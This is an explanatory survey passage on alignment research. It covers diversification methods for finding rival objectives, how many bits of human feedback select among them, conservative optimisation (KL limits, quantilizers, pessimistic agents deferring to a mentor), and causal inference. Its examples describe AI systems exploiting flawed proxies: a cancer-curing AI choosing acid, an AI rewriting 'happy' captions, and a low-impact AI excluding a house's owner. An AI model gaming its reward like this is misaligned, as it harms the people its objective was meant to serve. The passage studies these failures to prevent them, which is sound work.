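In *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same two steps to rewards. They knew of no earlier use of diversification in reinforcement learning. Their agent first trained on the original kind of level. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, moving mostly to the right and saving what it saw in the first 50 time steps.

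An algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared the saved images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent, which the researchers call "prudent", maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at two images, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the right outcome. The agent then trained on the chosen reward function for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, still without any real reward.

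The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels. They also tested a program that always moves right and jumps at random, because it often runs into the coin by accident.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Maximises the average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
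| Maximises the reward a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That ratio is 16.20 divided by 3.63, which are the two agents' gains over the program that always goes right. Without subtracting that program's score, the agent got the coin in about a fifth more levels than the standard agent did. It is reasonable to subtract the coins an agent would get by accident, but this leaves a very small number to divide by. The researchers also think it plausible that the standard agent's 3.63 points come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In that case the standard agent wasn't pursuing the coin, and the improvement can't be expressed as a ratio.

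The agents' behaviour is clearer evidence. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers did not train an agent on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from mistakes in the inferred reward and how many from a lack of skill at the game.

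ACE is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues say it can use unlabelled data and diversification, but they don't give its loss function or explain why it produced these two candidates. The experiment therefore shows that one answer from a person can redirect an agent once a good pair of candidates exists, but it provides much less evidence about how to obtain such a pair.

### Where the candidates come from

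In his AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Every training picture has either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so the pictures contain hundreds of usable features. If the unlabelled data include many pictures of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If they include digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful distinction is between the halves. The unlabelled data thus determine which features predict different labels, and Armstrong says that settling on only two of them is "a human judgment".

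In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the results depend on the unlabelled data. They define the *spurious ratio* as the share of unlabelled examples for which the shortcut gives the right answer. The ratio for the background is 0 if every cow in the unlabelled pictures stands on sand and every camel on grass, and 0.5 if animals and backgrounds are unrelated.

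For a task with points in a square and straight boundaries, they prove that each method finds the intended classifier at a different ratio. Suppose the first model has learned the shortcut. At a ratio of 0, the intended classifier contradicts the shortcut on every unlabelled example, which is what D-BAT seeks. DivDis then ends up with a diagonal boundary halfway between the two. At a ratio of 0.5, the intended classifier agrees with the shortcut exactly as often as chance would have it, which is what DivDis seeks. D-BAT then finds the exact reverse of the shortcut, which is the adversary that Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid. (For this comparison, Benoit and colleagues changed DivDis to train its classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does.)

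On the pictures of digits and vehicles, moving away from a method's best ratio reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Changing the strength of the penalty or the number of models didn't recover the lost accuracy. At a ratio near 1, both methods fell to chance because the unlabelled data no longer separated the shortcut from the intended feature. A designer can't calculate the ratio to choose between the methods without the correct labels for the new data. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two methods' losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a known ratio. Either approach would require some knowledge of the shortcut.

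The choice of network matters about as much. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with different architectures and kinds of pretraining, on the birds and on the household and office items. The second-best choice was 10 to 20 points worse than the best. No choice was best on both datasets, and a network's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its performance. Changing only the unlabelled data even reversed the ranking of two networks trained with D-BAT. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a convolutional one 56.7%. With another, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the convolutional one rose to 77.0%.

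Generating more candidates brought no meaningful improvement. With the second-best network on the birds, the best D-BAT model got 57.1% of the worst group right whether there were two models or five. The best DivDis head stayed near 50%, and its performance dropped with 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues also prove that variety alone does not guarantee a good candidate. For *n* unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there are 2*n* − 1 labellings of which any two agree on at most half the examples and none is right on more than half. If two pictures both show cows, for example, any two of the labellings "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel" agree on at most one picture, and none gets both right.

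Extra heads can help if the training data contain more than two separate cues. Lee and colleagues tested this on an existing set of pictures made of four parts, each of which predicted the label by itself: a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a small photograph. With four heads instead of two, the best accuracy at reading the house number rose from 66.5% to 75.1%. For the photograph, the hardest part, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, and a network trained to use the photograph reached 68.7%. If the designers had cared about the photograph, none of the four heads would have been worth choosing.

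Both methods also had trouble with larger problems. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, applied them to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and retrained only the last two layers of a large network. On slightly corrupted photographs, five models trained with either method gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture, fewer than the 1.09 from an ordinary ensemble with different random seeds.

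Rubinstein and colleagues then dropped the separate unlabelled set and penalised models for agreeing on training pictures that the ensemble did poorly on. The five models gave up to five different answers, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy on one set of unusual photographs from 37.9% to 43.0%. But one version of the ensemble also gave five different answers on ordinary test photographs, where the models should have agreed, so such disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect different readings of the task.

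An image generator can also supply the unlabelled data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trains 100 networks to disagree on generated pictures, and compares them with networks trained to disagree on real pictures in which the features are uncorrelated. The generated pictures help only if they combine features in ways the training data did not, such as a cow on sand.

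Knowing how an agent was trained can also narrow down the candidate goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects they had not trained on. A single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage rewarded something else. An agent first trained on crosses may therefore still value crosses after training on red rings, and its designers could add that to the list of rival goals. To do so, they would need a record of what the agent trained on and a way to describe it in terms of shapes and colours.

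### Rival rewards for language models

Lee, first author on DivDis, later applied the idea to reward models with Williams and colleagues in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024). People want different things from a chatbot, and a single reward model averages those preferences out. The team attached 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which made it only 0.03% larger. Each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from all converging on the same function, even though nothing in the training explicitly rewards them for differing.

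To adapt the model to a new user or task, the method (HyRe) collects a few labelled comparisons and gives head *k* the weight

*w*ₖ ∝ exp(−number of comparisons that head *k* gets wrong)

A head that gets five comparisons right has about 148 times the weight of one that gets all five wrong. The weights never fall to zero, so one mislabelled comparison can't eliminate a good head.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original model chose the better answer 88.4% of the time. The plain average of the heads scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads using one comparison for each part of the test gave 86.5%, using five gave 88.5%, and using ten gave 89.7%. The best possible weights, which the researchers found by using the test answers, gave 93.1%. So the heads could be combined into a considerably better reward model than the original, but ten comparisons for each part of the test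 achieved only some of that improvement.

HyRe did not help on four datasets in which the data themselves had changed, such as photographs from new places. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that no combination of the heads could express the right function. The heads encoded different preferences, which helped when people's preferences differed, but not when the new data required features that none of the heads had learned.

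Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a wrong reward without anyone choosing between models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a test in which a reward model has to find the odd one out in a list of five foods. In one set of training lists, four of the foods are fruits and one isn't, so "prefer whatever is not a fruit" fits as well as "prefer the odd one out". A model trained only on these lists often did no better than chance on other kinds of food. A model that also trained on unlabelled lists from the new category learned the intended rule. In a list of four vegetables and a sauce, nothing is a fruit, so the wrong rule no longer distinguishes between the items. This counts against the rule only if the new lists still have a right answer of the same kind, which the designers assumed when they chose the training method.

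### Counting the outside information

Labels, comparisons and assumptions about the new data all help identify the right candidate, and the information they provide can be measured in bits. If *N* candidates fit the training data equally well and are equally probable, identifying the right one takes log₂ *N* bits from outside that data. Two candidates take 1 bit, which is what the person supplied in CoinRun. Eight take 3 bits, and a thousand take about 10. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most 1 bit, and it supplies that much only if half the remaining candidates predict "yes" and half predict "no". If only one of eight predicts "yes", the answer supplies 0.54 bits on average. Answers that are wrong 10% of the time supply at most 0.53 bits each, so a person would have to answer about twice as many questions.

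If the network's inductive bias makes one candidate more probable, choosing the right one takes fewer bits of information on average. With odds of nine to one, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. But this helps only if the odds are right, and simplicity bias often makes the shortcut more probable.

Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels guarantee a good choice if a person labels randomly drawn target examples. To find the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ,

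*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

labels are enough, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. Suppose one head errs on 10% of the target data and the other on 50%. A 95% chance of choosing correctly then takes at most 55 labels. With 16 heads and the same gap, it takes 81. The number of candidates matters little, as the logarithm in log₂ *N* also suggests, but halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. Active querying usually needs far fewer, because it skips the examples on which the heads agree.

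A good list of candidates reduces the number of labels a person must supply. A hundred unlabelled pictures with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. If all of these were serious candidates, choosing between them would take 100 bits, and a person would have to label every picture. DivDis needs only a handful of labels because the shared network and the unlabelled data have already reduced the list to two. That reduction supplies most of the information needed to choose a labelling, but it is correct only if the network's biases and the mixture of unlabelled data suit the task.

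Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use bits directly to decide what a robot should ask. In their example, a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The user keeps the mug well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features such as these distances. From the variation in the demonstrations, the robot works out which features the user controlled carefully, and a language model estimates which are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it has learned about the laptop, assumes that the apple has a weight near zero, and treats the weight for the person as unknown. It then shows the user two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair that maximises

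*I* = *H*(*w*) − E[*H*(*w* | answer)]

Here *H*(*w*) is the uncertainty about the weights, in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty expected to remain after the answer. The two movements will differ mainly in how close they come to the person, since almost all the uncertainty is there. In simulations with few questions, this method recovered the reward up to 30.8% better than the standard method, which starts from everything the demonstrations seem to imply, including the mistakes.

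The robot also tells the user which feature to focus on. In a user study, these explanations improved the learned reward, and they worked best when combined with the better-chosen questions. So an answer provides its bit of information only if the person answering notices the relevant difference. That person doesn't need to understand neural networks, but they do have to recognise a cow to label one on sand, and to know that CoinRun is about the coin to choose between two images from the game.

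However, images are harder to interpret than labels. An image with a high score shows the agent near a coin, but also at a certain height, on a certain kind of ground and away from the wall. The person has to guess which of these features the candidate reward responds to. More images would help if they varied the other features, but they would have to be selected to do so. A language model could perhaps do some of the selecting, but some questions can't be answered by looking at images.

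If the right candidate isn't on the list, no number of bits will select it, so Benoit and colleagues consider diversification the more critical of the two steps. The choosing step may not even reveal that the right candidate is missing. When two heads disagree about a picture with two possible labels, one of them must be right, so the first label always appears to confirm a head. Labels for more pictures would expose a bad head, because one that is right only by chance has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten in a row. A person choosing between two images can't indicate that both candidates are wrong unless "neither" is an allowed answer. Even then, the system has to generate new candidates without knowing which feature it missed.

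## Acting cautiously while the objective is uncertain

A system often has to act before anyone has chosen between its candidate objectives, and sometimes none of them is right. Armstrong's AI tried its candidates in turn with the blue door and the red window. A system can't do that if some of the available actions would be disastrous and it doesn't know which, so it has to limit how far it pursues an objective that may be wrong.

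### Pushing a proxy to extremes

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In *extremal Goodhart*, optimization pushes the proxy to values that occur only in unusual situations, where nobody has observed how it relates to the goal. The assumed relation may have been a simplification that was accurate only in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

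*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example, in which a language model gives one of three answers and a reward model scores them:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the answers the model ordinarily gives, so the reward model would look reliable in a test on a sample of them. But C, the worst answer, has the highest reward. A system that always picks the answer with the highest reward therefore gives C every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

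### Scalpel, laser or acid

Armstrong's example of extremal Goodhart is an AI that has to cure cancer. It has watched surgeons cut out tumours, and after each operation it received a score based on roughly how many cancerous cells remained. It can copy the surgeons using a scalpel, remove tumours much more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which would leave no cancerous cells.

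Imitating the surgeons is the safe choice, but then the AI can't do much better than they did. It could imitate only the operations with the best scores. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) works out when this helps, by comparing it with imitating operations that were successful by the true standard:

(gain from imitating high scores) / (gain from imitating true successes) = √(*Ĩ*/*I*) × correlation

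Here *Ĩ* measures how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of a high score, and *I* measures how strongly it affects the chance of a true success. The correlation is between how much better than usual each action is at producing a high score and how much better it is at producing a true success. In situations where the correlation is negative, imitating the best-scoring surgeons is worse than imitating all of them. If it is positive, the AI improves, but only by recombining things that surgeons already do.

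Lasers and acid are both absent from the AI's data, so it needs another way to distinguish them. Armstrong suggests that it look at patients' follow-up records. Patients whose operations scored high were more likely to survive and live for some years afterwards. Because they lived longer, they also paid more taxes and were more prone to dementia. They thanked the surgeon more often, and they complained more about pain, since patients whose operations had failed had other things to complain about. The AI can then try to raise its score while keeping all these features about as common as they were after past successes.

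Armstrong describes this in words. One way to write it is

maximise E[score] subject to *D*(*P*_plan ‖ *P*_past) ≤ δ

where *P*_past is how often each feature followed a successful operation, *P*_plan is how often the AI expects it under its plan, and δ is the largest permitted difference. *D* can be the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), which is zero if *P* and *Q* are the same and grows as *P* makes common what *Q* made rare. The numbers below are invented, and the last column adds up the divergences of the three features, using natural logarithms.

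| Plan | Cancer cells left | Survive operation | Complain of pain | Later dementia | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel, as in the past | 1,000 | 95% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| Laser | 100 | 98% | 50% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Laser with pain relief and dementia prevention | 100 | 98% | 20% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Careless laser | 100 | 70% | 60% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Acid | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.02 |

With δ at 0.1, the AI chooses the plain laser. It rejects the acid without knowing that death is bad, only because dead patients are rare among past successes. The main benefit of caution is that it can prevent a disaster even when the AI doesn't know why the outcome would be bad.

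But the AI also withholds pain relief and leaves the risk of dementia unchanged. For the same reason, it would make sure that its patients thanked the surgeon and filled in their tax returns. The records contain no information about which of these correlates people want, which they tolerate, and which they would like to be rid of.

Changing δ doesn't solve this. At 0.01, the AI has to go back to the scalpel. At 0.4, it is allowed to relieve pain, but also to use the careless laser, which kills 30% of patients. At 5, it is allowed to use the acid too. No value of δ permits the pain relief and rules out the extra deaths, because the divergence counts improvements and harms alike, and here the pain relief is the larger change.

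Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty with penalizing an AI's impact, meaning how much it changes the world compared with doing nothing, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An AI told to build a house with little impact could score better by keeping the owner out of the finished house, since living there would affect the owner's life and the local economy.

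### Assuming the worst

A cautious system can also consider what its objective might have left out and prepare for the worst of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this in inverse reward design, which treats Alice's reward for her driving robot as evidence about what she wants. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour they truly value in the training environment. If *r̃* is the reward Alice wrote and *r* a candidate for what she wants, then

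*P*(*r̃* | *r*) ∝ exp(β E[*r*(ξ)])

where ξ is the robot's behaviour in training when it follows *r̃*, and a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate *r*.

Candidate rewards that differ only in how they score lava keep their prior odds, because training included no lava. The robot therefore plans for all of them. Suppose a short cut across lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −92 if it isn't, while a detour is worth 5 either way. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour. One of the CoinRun agents instead maximised the average of its two candidate rewards. A robot that did the same here would cross the lava if it assigned harm a probability below 3%.

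*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions of this caution. The robot can judge each state, or a whole route, by the candidate reward that gives it the lowest value, or it can compare each state with a reference point. The reference point matters because adding a constant to a candidate reward doesn't change which route of a given length is best under it, but can change which candidate gives the lowest value.

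The robot would avoid a new bridge as firmly as lava if bridges were also missing from training and some candidate objective penalised them. Armstrong regards this as the extreme form of conservatism and wants his AI to learn to be less conservative.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that assuming the worst can prevent disasters that nobody has described. Their agent has many hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions and which rewards follow. An agent that is 95% pessimistic takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover more than 95% of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them:

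plan = argmax over π of ( min over ν in the top hypotheses of *V*(π, ν) )

where *V*(π, ν) is the expected reward of plan π if hypothesis ν is true. The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person, and who can choose an action in its place. At each step, the agent estimates how well the mentor would do and defers if this beats its own worst case by a random margin. It always defers if every plan has a worst case of zero.

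The safety proof relies on a pessimistic hypothesis about events that have never happened, such as a surgeon dissolving a patient. If the agent's range of hypotheses is wide enough, then for any such event it includes one that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. No evidence gathered before the event can distinguish this hypothesis from the true one. The same underspecification that lets a wrong objective survive training therefore also prevents the agent from ruling out the pessimistic hypothesis. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always has this hypothesis in its top set, so any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

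If the agent's pessimism is *p* and the paranoid hypothesis has prior probability *w*, then the agent never causes the event for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − *p*)/*w*

For a hypothesis with a prior probability *w* of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a pessimism *p* of 0.99999999. Events that are complicated to describe will usually have a smaller *w* and require even higher pessimism. Someone has to choose *p*, though they don't have to list the events. The guarantee is useful only if the mentor would not cause the disaster either.

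Cohen and Hutter also prove that, even with this much caution, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. It can even earn more than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to decide between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

These results are about an ideal agent, and the calculations are feasible only when its hypotheses are very simple. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. The first painless cancer operation is as unprecedented as the first acid bath, so an agent pessimistic enough to rule out both would leave its mentor to invent the painless operation.

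### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Other methods limit how far a system's actions, rather than their outcomes, may depart from a trusted policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced one of these, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor designed as an alternative to agents that maximise. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the way people usually do a task. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best fraction *q* of what the base policy would do, and picks from it at random.

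No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. So for any cost that is never negative,

E[cost under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[cost under the base policy]

The designers don't need to know what the harm is. If people cause an accident once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. Any policy that offers such a guarantee against every possible harm must limit how much more often it takes each action than people do, because the harm might come entirely from the one action it has made much more common. Within that limit, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy score.

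With the three answers in the first table, a quantilizer that keeps the top half of ordinary answers would average 0.88 in quality, compared with 0.74 for the original model. Keeping the top tenth gives 0.80, and keeping the top fiftieth leaves only the bad answer C. The best fraction to keep, *q*, depends on how common bad answers are among the high-scoring ones, which the reward doesn't show.

The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With *q* = ½ at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as before.

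Armstrong objects that there is no obvious value for *q*, since people would have to guess both how harmfully the AI could exploit the proxy and how much they must hold it back. He expects a limit on outcome features to be easier to set, because people can tell whether a particular feature matters more easily than whether the top 1% of actions is safe.

Developers of language models mostly use a different limit. They train the model π to maximise

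E[*U*(π)] − λ *D*(π ‖ π₀)

where *U* is the score from a reward model, π₀ is the model before this training, *D* is the KL divergence and λ sets the size of the penalty. The reward model has learned from text similar to what π₀ writes, so the penalty should keep π where the scores are reliable.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely. In the paper, the reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. Whether it fails depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

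Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand raises the average reward by about 10 or more (0.001 × 10,000), and its divergence from the original model is only about 0.01. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00015. So a policy can have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the original model without any improvement in its true value. If the probability were *e*^−*t* instead, which isn't heavy-tailed, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10.

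This is because the KL divergence averages over all answers, so it permits a very large change in the probability of a very rare one. The first policy made the worst errors 100,000 times as likely, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could have made them at most 100 times as likely.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy reaches any desired true value as the penalty shrinks, provided that neither the error nor the true value is heavy-tailed, the two are independent, and true value has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, and the scores of ordinary text roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors are not heavy-tailed. They also searched directly for text that one of the models overrated. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

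The favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, but real errors probably are not. For example, if a reward favours long answers, its error grows with an answer's length, which also affects how good the answer is. Also, although harmful policies are known to exist, training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. They note that a reward with an upper limit would prevent the catastrophic case.

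Limiting divergence from a trusted policy does not help if that policy already does the wrong thing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a model with five possible outputs, where the original policy has an average true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. As the penalty for divergence gets weaker, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second proxy's largest error is the same size but is on an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. A system that can only choose from a small family of policies ends at 0.60 with the first proxy but falls as low as 0.04 with the second.

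### How much caution is enough

Each of these methods has a parameter (δ, *p*, *q* or λ) that controls how cautious the system is. If it is set too cautiously, the system is hardly useful. In the 2026 post *Value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong says that low-impact AI designs, which he worked on for years, "kind of work", but only for very specific tasks that people have set up in very specific ways.

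An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why the right setting is hard to find. People value the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Since beauty is hard to measure, they maximise happiness alone, which brings *x* to about 4.25 and *y* to 0. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if they start with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they start with 2 of each. Whether maximising happiness helps therefore depends on the starting true value, which nobody knows because beauty wasn't measured.

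*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general version of this for very capable agents. Unless people supply an astronomical number of bits about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting proxy causes a catastrophe. But however few bits they supply, there is some proxy that would improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities were limited enough. The proof shows that a useful limit exists, but not where it is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

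An AI can partly account for errors in its objective by itself. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an AI that knows its proxy *V* differs from the true objective, *V* + *W*, by an unknown amount *W*. If every *W* is as likely as its opposite, the unknown part cancels out on average and the AI maximises *V* as if it were the true objective. But if the AI also knows that maximising *V* would be worse than some default policy, it can rule out many versions of *W* without ruling out their opposites. *W* then no longer cancels out, and maximising *V* is no longer the best policy.

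A reader replied that the AI would then find a very different policy that also scores very high by exploiting the proxy. Unless the AI knows something about the structure of *W*, learning that one policy is bad tells it little about the others. Another reader used an example much like Neth's to show that the AI could know the form of the true objective, the number of missing factors and the form of the resource limit, and still not know when to stop. Someone else in the discussion conceded that a single bit of information doesn't help much.

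In his second post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong also suggests that an AI should suspect a candidate objective that suddenly becomes very easy to satisfy. For example, people's smiles have always gone along with happiness, and making people smile has usually taken some effort. If an AI finds a way to make everyone smile with almost no effort, the smiles probably no longer indicate happiness.

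This needs little knowledge of smiles, because the AI only has to compare how well it can satisfy the objective now with how well anyone could before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool makes a proxy suddenly easy to satisfy in 20% of cases and a true goal in 1%. A sudden jump is then 20 times as likely for a proxy as for a true goal. If the AI had put the odds at nine to one that the candidate objective was the true goal, it should now put them at about two to one that the candidate is only a proxy.

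Real progress can look the same, however. Vaccines suddenly made some diseases easy to prevent, and the laser in the surgery example also raises the score suddenly. The two percentages would have to come from experience with many goals and proxies, and Armstrong offers neither a threshold nor an experiment. The signal also misses errors that don't make anything easier, as in CoinRun, where running to the right is as easy after the coin moves as before.

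The signal works better when combined with checks on things the objective doesn't mention. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* gives the example of an AI that must put hot coffee on a user's desk within five minutes. Before acting, the AI checks whether its plan uses the kettle and the coffee in the cupboard, and whether it keeps the building's energy use, the noise level, the number of people in the house and everyone's spending within normal limits. An abnormal result is a warning that the plan exploits the objective. The method works only if a person chooses the checks carefully, and that person already knows how people make coffee.

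### Permission to depart from the past

To keep the AI from preserving pain and dementia, Armstrong proposes that people tell it which features it may ignore or reduce. They can also describe operations better than any in the records, such as one that leaves no cancer and no pain, costs little and lets the patient go home quickly.

Suppose people permit any reduction in pain or dementia, so these reductions no longer count towards the divergence. In the invented numbers, the divergence for the laser with pain relief drops from 0.37 to 0.01, while the careless laser stays at 0.32 and the acid at 3.00. A δ of 0.1 now permits the good operation and excludes both bad ones, which no value of δ could do before. The AI may still see no reason to relieve pain, since both lasers leave the same number of cancer cells. It needs to learn that reducing pain is desirable as well as permitted.

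Armstrong sorts his six correlates into desirable, incidental and undesirable ones, which takes little information, at most 6 × log₂ 3, or about 9.5 bits. But that information is about human values, and no number of additional surgical records would have supplied it.

People may also not think to mention the limits of what they approve. Approving of less pain doesn't mean approving of keeping patients drugged and cheerful for the rest of their lives. Armstrong's AI would therefore reduce pain only until other features that usually accompany less pain, such as signs of a good life, start to disappear. It would begin with small changes and ask for feedback before making larger ones. It would also allow an extra margin for error, because people tend to underestimate their uncertainty and may like its proposals for the wrong reasons.

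A person's feedback is useful only if they understand what the AI proposes to do. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but meaningless to them, so the AI has to summarise. Armstrong points out in *Value generalisation theory of change* that deciding which details are important enough to include is itself a value judgment, and that it gets harder in less familiar situations. In *Value generalisation 2*, he argues that an AI that could pick out the relevant features would also be better at involving a person in the decision. But such an AI would already have some of the understanding that acting cautiously was supposed to make unnecessary.

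A permission also has to refer to something in the AI's description of the world. Armstrong admits that the features his AI finds are unlikely to match human words as neatly as his list does. Even on his list, the records contain complaints about pain rather than pain itself. If people permit the AI to reduce pain and it applies this to complaints, it could sedate patients or discourage them from speaking up, and neither would count towards the divergence any more.

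## Telling causes from correlates and outcomes from measurements

On AXRP, Armstrong gives a simpler example of the problem with pain and complaints. An AI learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on the picture and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", and the AI gets more reward for the happy pictures. It then gains the ability to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on a picture of somebody who isn't smiling, a combination that never occurred in training.

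Given unlabelled pictures in which face and word disagree, diversification can produce one classifier that goes by the face and another that goes by the word. But it can't determine which one the designers meant, because they could have used exactly the same pictures and rewards if they had wanted a program that reads captions.

People choose the face because they know how such pictures are made. A person's mood changes their face, and someone who has seen the face writes the word. Writing "happy" on a picture doesn't change the person's mood. An AI might be able to learn some of this causal knowledge from data.

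### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *Association* concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. *Intervention* concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how far apart the answers can be. In its example, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop.

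In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if nobody got it, 40% would. The records make the drug look helpful because doctors gave it mainly to the patients it helps. About 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment can measure this counterfactual directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

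Now consider another model, in which resistance plays no part. Chance alone decides who gets the drug, 29% of patients get it, and it raises the survival rate from 32% to 74%. Records of treatment and survival would look identical under both models:

| | Doctors choose resistant patients | Chance decides who is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among treated patients | 74% | 74% |
| Survival among untreated patients | 32% | 32% |
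| Survival if everyone is treated | 25% | 74% |
| Survival if nobody is treated | 40% | 32% |

An official choosing between treating everyone and treating nobody should treat nobody under one model and everyone under the other. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the official choose.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For any causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but different effects of interventions. Experiments almost never determine all the counterfactuals either. A causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

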